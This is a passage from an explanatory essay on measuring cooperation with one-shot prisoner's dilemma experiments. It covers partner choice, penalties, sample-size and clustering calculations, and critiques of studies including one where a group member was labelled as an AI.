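Experimenters pair players at random, but Ruth may have asked to work with Daniel. If people can choose their colleagues, even a selfish person benefits from a reputation for doing his share, so he may cooperate more at work than in an anonymous game. Kölle and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Mark Bernard, Jack Fanning and Sevgi Yuksel in which people cooperated more in a repeated gift-exchange game when they could choose a cooperative partner.

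Partner choice could also make the one-shot game more informative. A conditional cooperator may stop cooperating in a mixed group to avoid being exploited, but among other cooperators she can cooperate as she would like to. The large gap between prosocial and selfish groups suggests that individual preferences matter more when similar people work together.

But this requires people to recognise cooperators. If 44% of potential partners are prosocial, as in the German experiments, and first impressions of both types are right 60% of the time, choosing someone who seems prosocial would raise the chance of getting a prosocial partner to only 54%. People can also do worse than chance. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants were more likely to reject people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. Colleagues who know each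 other's past work should choose better.

### Contracts and managers

Contracts and managers can change the payoffs. If a manager takes $2.50 from anyone who defects in the $5 Santa Barbara game, defecting on a cooperator pays $4.50 instead of $7, and mutual defection costs each player 50 cents instead of paying $2. Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does, so selfish and generous people should both cooperate. Colleagues can have a similar effect without a manager. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) describes research in which free riding fell dramatically when group members could punish each other.

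Penalties work less well when defection is hard to see. If the manager notices only one defection in four, the penalty has to be more than $8 to deter a selfish player who expects her partner to cooperate. Ruth and Daniel's manager can easily check whether the report arrived on time, but not whether Daniel spent an extra hour looking for errors in Ruth's calculations. The one-shot game should therefore be a worse guide to the parts of a job that a manager can check than to the parts that depend on goodwill, such as reporting a faulty trailer when nobody would know who had left it.

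## Can the game show that a treatment made people more cooperative?

A month of working together might also change how Ruth and Daniel treat other people. To test whether group work has this effect, a researcher can randomly assign half of a sample to work in groups and the other half to work alone, then have everyone play a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The two halves differ only by chance at the start, so if the group workers cooperate clearly more often in the game, the group work is the likely cause.

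The game should be played once, with a stranger. Someone who cooperates with a former groupmate may just be returning a favour, and someone in a repeated game may cooperate for later gain. *Growing Cooperation* (Suchon, Kirchsteiger and Lenaerts, 2024) found that people cooperated more in a group of eight if they had first been in smaller groups. But it measured this with repeated games among the same eight people, so some may have cooperated to influence how the others would treat them later.

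### Why a noisy choice can still compare averages

A single choice is a poor guide to how cooperative a person is, but this matters much less when researchers compare averages. The cooperation rate in a random sample has the same standard error whether half the population always cooperates and half never does, or everyone decides by tossing a coin, so researchers need the same sample size in either case.

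Noise still makes a treatment's effect harder to detect, because it shrinks the measured difference. Suppose a treatment turns 10% of people from defectors into cooperators, but one choice in five is random because people misread the table or click without thinking. The cooperation rate will rise by 8 points instead of 10, and the researcher will need about 605 people in each condition instead of 385 to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

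### How many people the comparison needs

The figure of 385 comes from a power calculation. Power is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the cooperation rate is *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in the other, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

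The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, because a true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide to give 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number:

| Rise in cooperation | People per condition, all independent | People per condition, working in groups of three |
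|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 2,190 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 540 |
| 50% to 65% | 165 | 235 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 125 |

Letting players choose how much to give can reduce the required sample size. When Tokyo students could give any part of 150 yen, their gifts had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, compared with 50 for an all-or-nothing choice at a cooperation rate of 50%. With a standard deviation of 34 points, about 180 people per condition would be enough to detect a ten-point rise in the average gift. Having everyone also play once before the treatment helps slightly. If the two choices correlate at 0.45, adjusting for the first reduces the required sample by about a fifth. However, playing twice may alert people to what the researcher is studying.

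### Why groupmates don't count as separate people

The numbers in the last column of the table are higher because people who work together influence each other. If one member of a group does nothing, the other two may both become less willing to cooperate with anyone. Their two defections then have the same cause, and a researcher who counts them as independent will overestimate how much evidence there is. The final game doesn't add to this problem if players choose without seeing each other's choices.

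The size of the correction depends on the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike members of the same group are. With *m* people in each group and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table assumes a ρ of 0.2, so the factor for groups of three is 1.4. Even a small correlation matters in large groups. If ρ is 0.1 and the researcher gives everyone in a 16-person session the same treatment, the factor is 2.5, and 100 people provide as much information as 40 independent ones.

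### Groups with a member labelled as AI

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used a similar design in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* to test whether having an AI in a group weakens cooperation. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and put them in groups of three people and one bot. Some groups learned that the fourth player was an AI, while others believed it was human.

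The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 100 tokens. The software multiplied the total contribution by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four members. Depending on the group, the bot contributed everything, nothing, or the average from the previous round. Players saw only the group's total contribution. Afterwards, each person played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

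Mutzner and colleagues predicted that cooperation would carry over to the prisoner's dilemma more strongly from the groups that seemed entirely human. They found no significant difference between the 114 people in those groups and the 122 in the groups with a supposed AI. About half the people cooperated when the bot had been labelled human, whichever strategy it had followed. About two thirds cooperated when the supposed AI had matched the group's average, but each combination of label and strategy had only about 40 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

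With 236 people split almost evenly, the difference between the two cooperation rates has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The experiment had 80% power only if the true difference was at least about 18 points, and it would have detected a true difference of ten points about one time in three. Even if the two observed rates had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from 13 points below zero to 13 points above.

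These figures treat all 236 people as independent, but those people came from only about 80 groups. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the detectable difference rises to about 22 points. The paper reports about 40 independent observations for each combination of label and strategy, but this counts people instead of groups, and each combination had only 13 or 14 groups.

The researchers planned to base the sample size on a pilot study. They abandoned that plan because the pilot effects were close to zero, which meant they would have needed an unrealistically large sample. It is better to calculate the sample size from the smallest difference that would matter. If that was ten points in the prisoner's dilemma, they would have needed at least 770 people, more than three times as many as they had.

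The latest version of the paper adds a test of whether the two labels produced practically the same contributions in the public goods game. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens out of 100, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95, so the researchers concluded that contributions were equivalent to within five tokens. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the prisoner's dilemma because each person made ten graded decisions. However, the statistical model allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, and it adjusted for contributions in the previous round, which the label could have affected. The researchers did not run an equivalence test on the prisoner's dilemma, where the evidence can rule out only a large effect.

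The final game also differed from the design described above. Participants believed their partner was another member of their group, so they may have been responding to that group's behaviour. In fact, the partner was simulated and always cooperated. When asked at the end, 44 people (18.6%) said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them did not change the conclusion about contributions.

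The treatment may also have been too weak to change how people played. The bot was one player in four, and nobody could see what it contributed. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if they could see an AI's individual choices.

### Cooperative and uncooperative environments

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand gave people a much stronger treatment. At a Harvard laboratory, 96 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners for up to 20 minutes. In the cooperative environment, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and the payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. In the uncooperative environment, the chance was 1/8 and T was 6.

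Selfish players can gain from cooperating when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/4 in the first environment and 2/5 in the second. The actual chance met this threshold only in the first environment, so selfish players had good reason to cooperate there but none in the second. As intended, people mostly cooperated in the first environment and mostly defected in the second.

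Everyone then made choices in several one-shot games, with no feedback until the end:

| One-shot choice | After the cooperative environment | After the uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed to a public good | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Share given in a dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned by second movers in a trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| First movers who sent their money in a trust game | 54.6% | 46.2% |

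The first three differences were statistically significant, but the fourth was not. First movers in the trust game had to send everything or nothing, and the standard error of that difference was about 10 points, compared with about 4 for the public goods and dictator games. The prisoner's dilemma has the same all-or-nothing format, so if Peysakhovich and Rand had used it as their only outcome, they could easily have missed the effect.

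The significant results are less secure than they look, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to each environment, three to each. There are only 20 ways to choose three sessions out of six, so even if all three cooperative sessions had produced more generosity than the other three, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. The researchers adjusted for sessions, but such adjustments are unreliable with only six. Some participants can change the results of a whole session. In two cooperative sessions of the researchers' second experiment, on punishment, some persistent defectors lowered cooperation for everyone.

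Their online replication avoided this problem. Each of 237 Mechanical Turk workers played against strategies that other workers had chosen, which were all tit-for-tat in one condition and constant defection in the other. Participants couldn't influence each other, so each one counted as a separate observation. Each participant then divided 80 cents with someone who had not played the earlier games. Those who had met tit-for-tat players gave 27.4%, compared with 16.5% for those who had met defectors. This is the project's best evidence that experience with some people can change how a person treats others.

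Neither experiment included a neutral condition, so the cooperative environment may have made people more generous, the uncooperative one may have made them less generous, or both may have happened. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) did include one. In that experiment, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, in groups of four. In some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a minimum lost all their income from that game for the round. Other groups had no such rule in either game.

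The rule increased contributions even in the game it didn't cover, by about 3 of each player's 20 points. Afterwards everyone played a one-shot public goods game with their own group and then another with strangers. People who had played under a rule contributed significantly more in both. For their main comparisons, Engl and colleagues treated each group of four as a single observation, giving 68 observations instead of 272.

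Milder treatments are harder to study. *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017) reports four tests of whether a moral nudge in one game affected behaviour in a second. In two of them, the second game was a prisoner's dilemma. No single test was significant (p = 0.11 to 0.89). The combined effect was significant (p = 0.034), but its confidence interval ran from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

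### Other reasons for a difference

People may cooperate more after a treatment because they guess that the researcher wants them to, which economists call a demand effect. Gächter and colleagues guarded against it by giving each person in their second study only one game. Randomly assigning each person to one condition offers the same protection, because nobody sees the other.

Participants may still connect the two parts of an experiment, especially if the first contains a moral message. Peysakhovich and Rand changed only the payoffs and the length of the games, and never encouraged anyone to cooperate. A researcher can also run the final game as a separate study on another day, so that fewer people make the connection.

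A treatment can also change what people expect from others instead of what they want. After the uncooperative environment, first movers in the trust game expected to get back 33 units, compared with 48 after the cooperative one. Lower expectations alone could reduce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The dictator game rules out this explanation because the recipient makes no choice. The online replication also used recipients from outside the experiment, since people could otherwise have judged the recipients by the players they had just met.

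A researcher who wants to keep the prisoner's dilemma can use the sequential version and ask people how they would respond to a partner who has already cooperated. Engl and colleagues similarly used a public goods game in which they paid people for accurate guesses about others' contributions, and separately asked how much each person would give at every possible level of contribution by the others. The rule had raised both the guesses and the willingness to match others, even with strangers. They could not have separated these two effects with only a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma.

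Money from the first task is another possible cause, because people who cooperated successfully are richer and may feel able to be generous. In the Harvard experiment, people earned an average of 166 units in the cooperative environment and 81 in the uncooperative one, a gap of nearly $3. Peysakhovich and Rand offset this by starting the first group with 40 units and the second with 150, so the people from the cooperative environment ended up slightly poorer. Engl and colleagues made no such correction. Students under a rule set by the researchers earned about 14.5 points more per round than those without one, worth roughly €4.50 over the whole task in Maastricht. Paying everyone the same fixed fee for the first task would remove the difference, as long as the treatment doesn't depend on people earning money by cooperating.

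Even a real effect may disappear quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two earlier experiments in which the rules stopped supporting cooperation partway through. People cooperated more at first, but cooperation soon fell to a very low level. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that a workplace would renew the effect every day, which is plausible for people who keep working there but not for people who attend a single workshop.

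To find out how long an effect lasts, a researcher has to delay the final game. Randomly assigning some people to play immediately and others a week later would show whether the effect had faded, but detecting the complete disappearance of a ten-point rise would take about 3,100 people. Having everyone play a week later would test whether a ten-point rise is still there, and would take only about 770 people, plus enough extra to replace those who don't come back.
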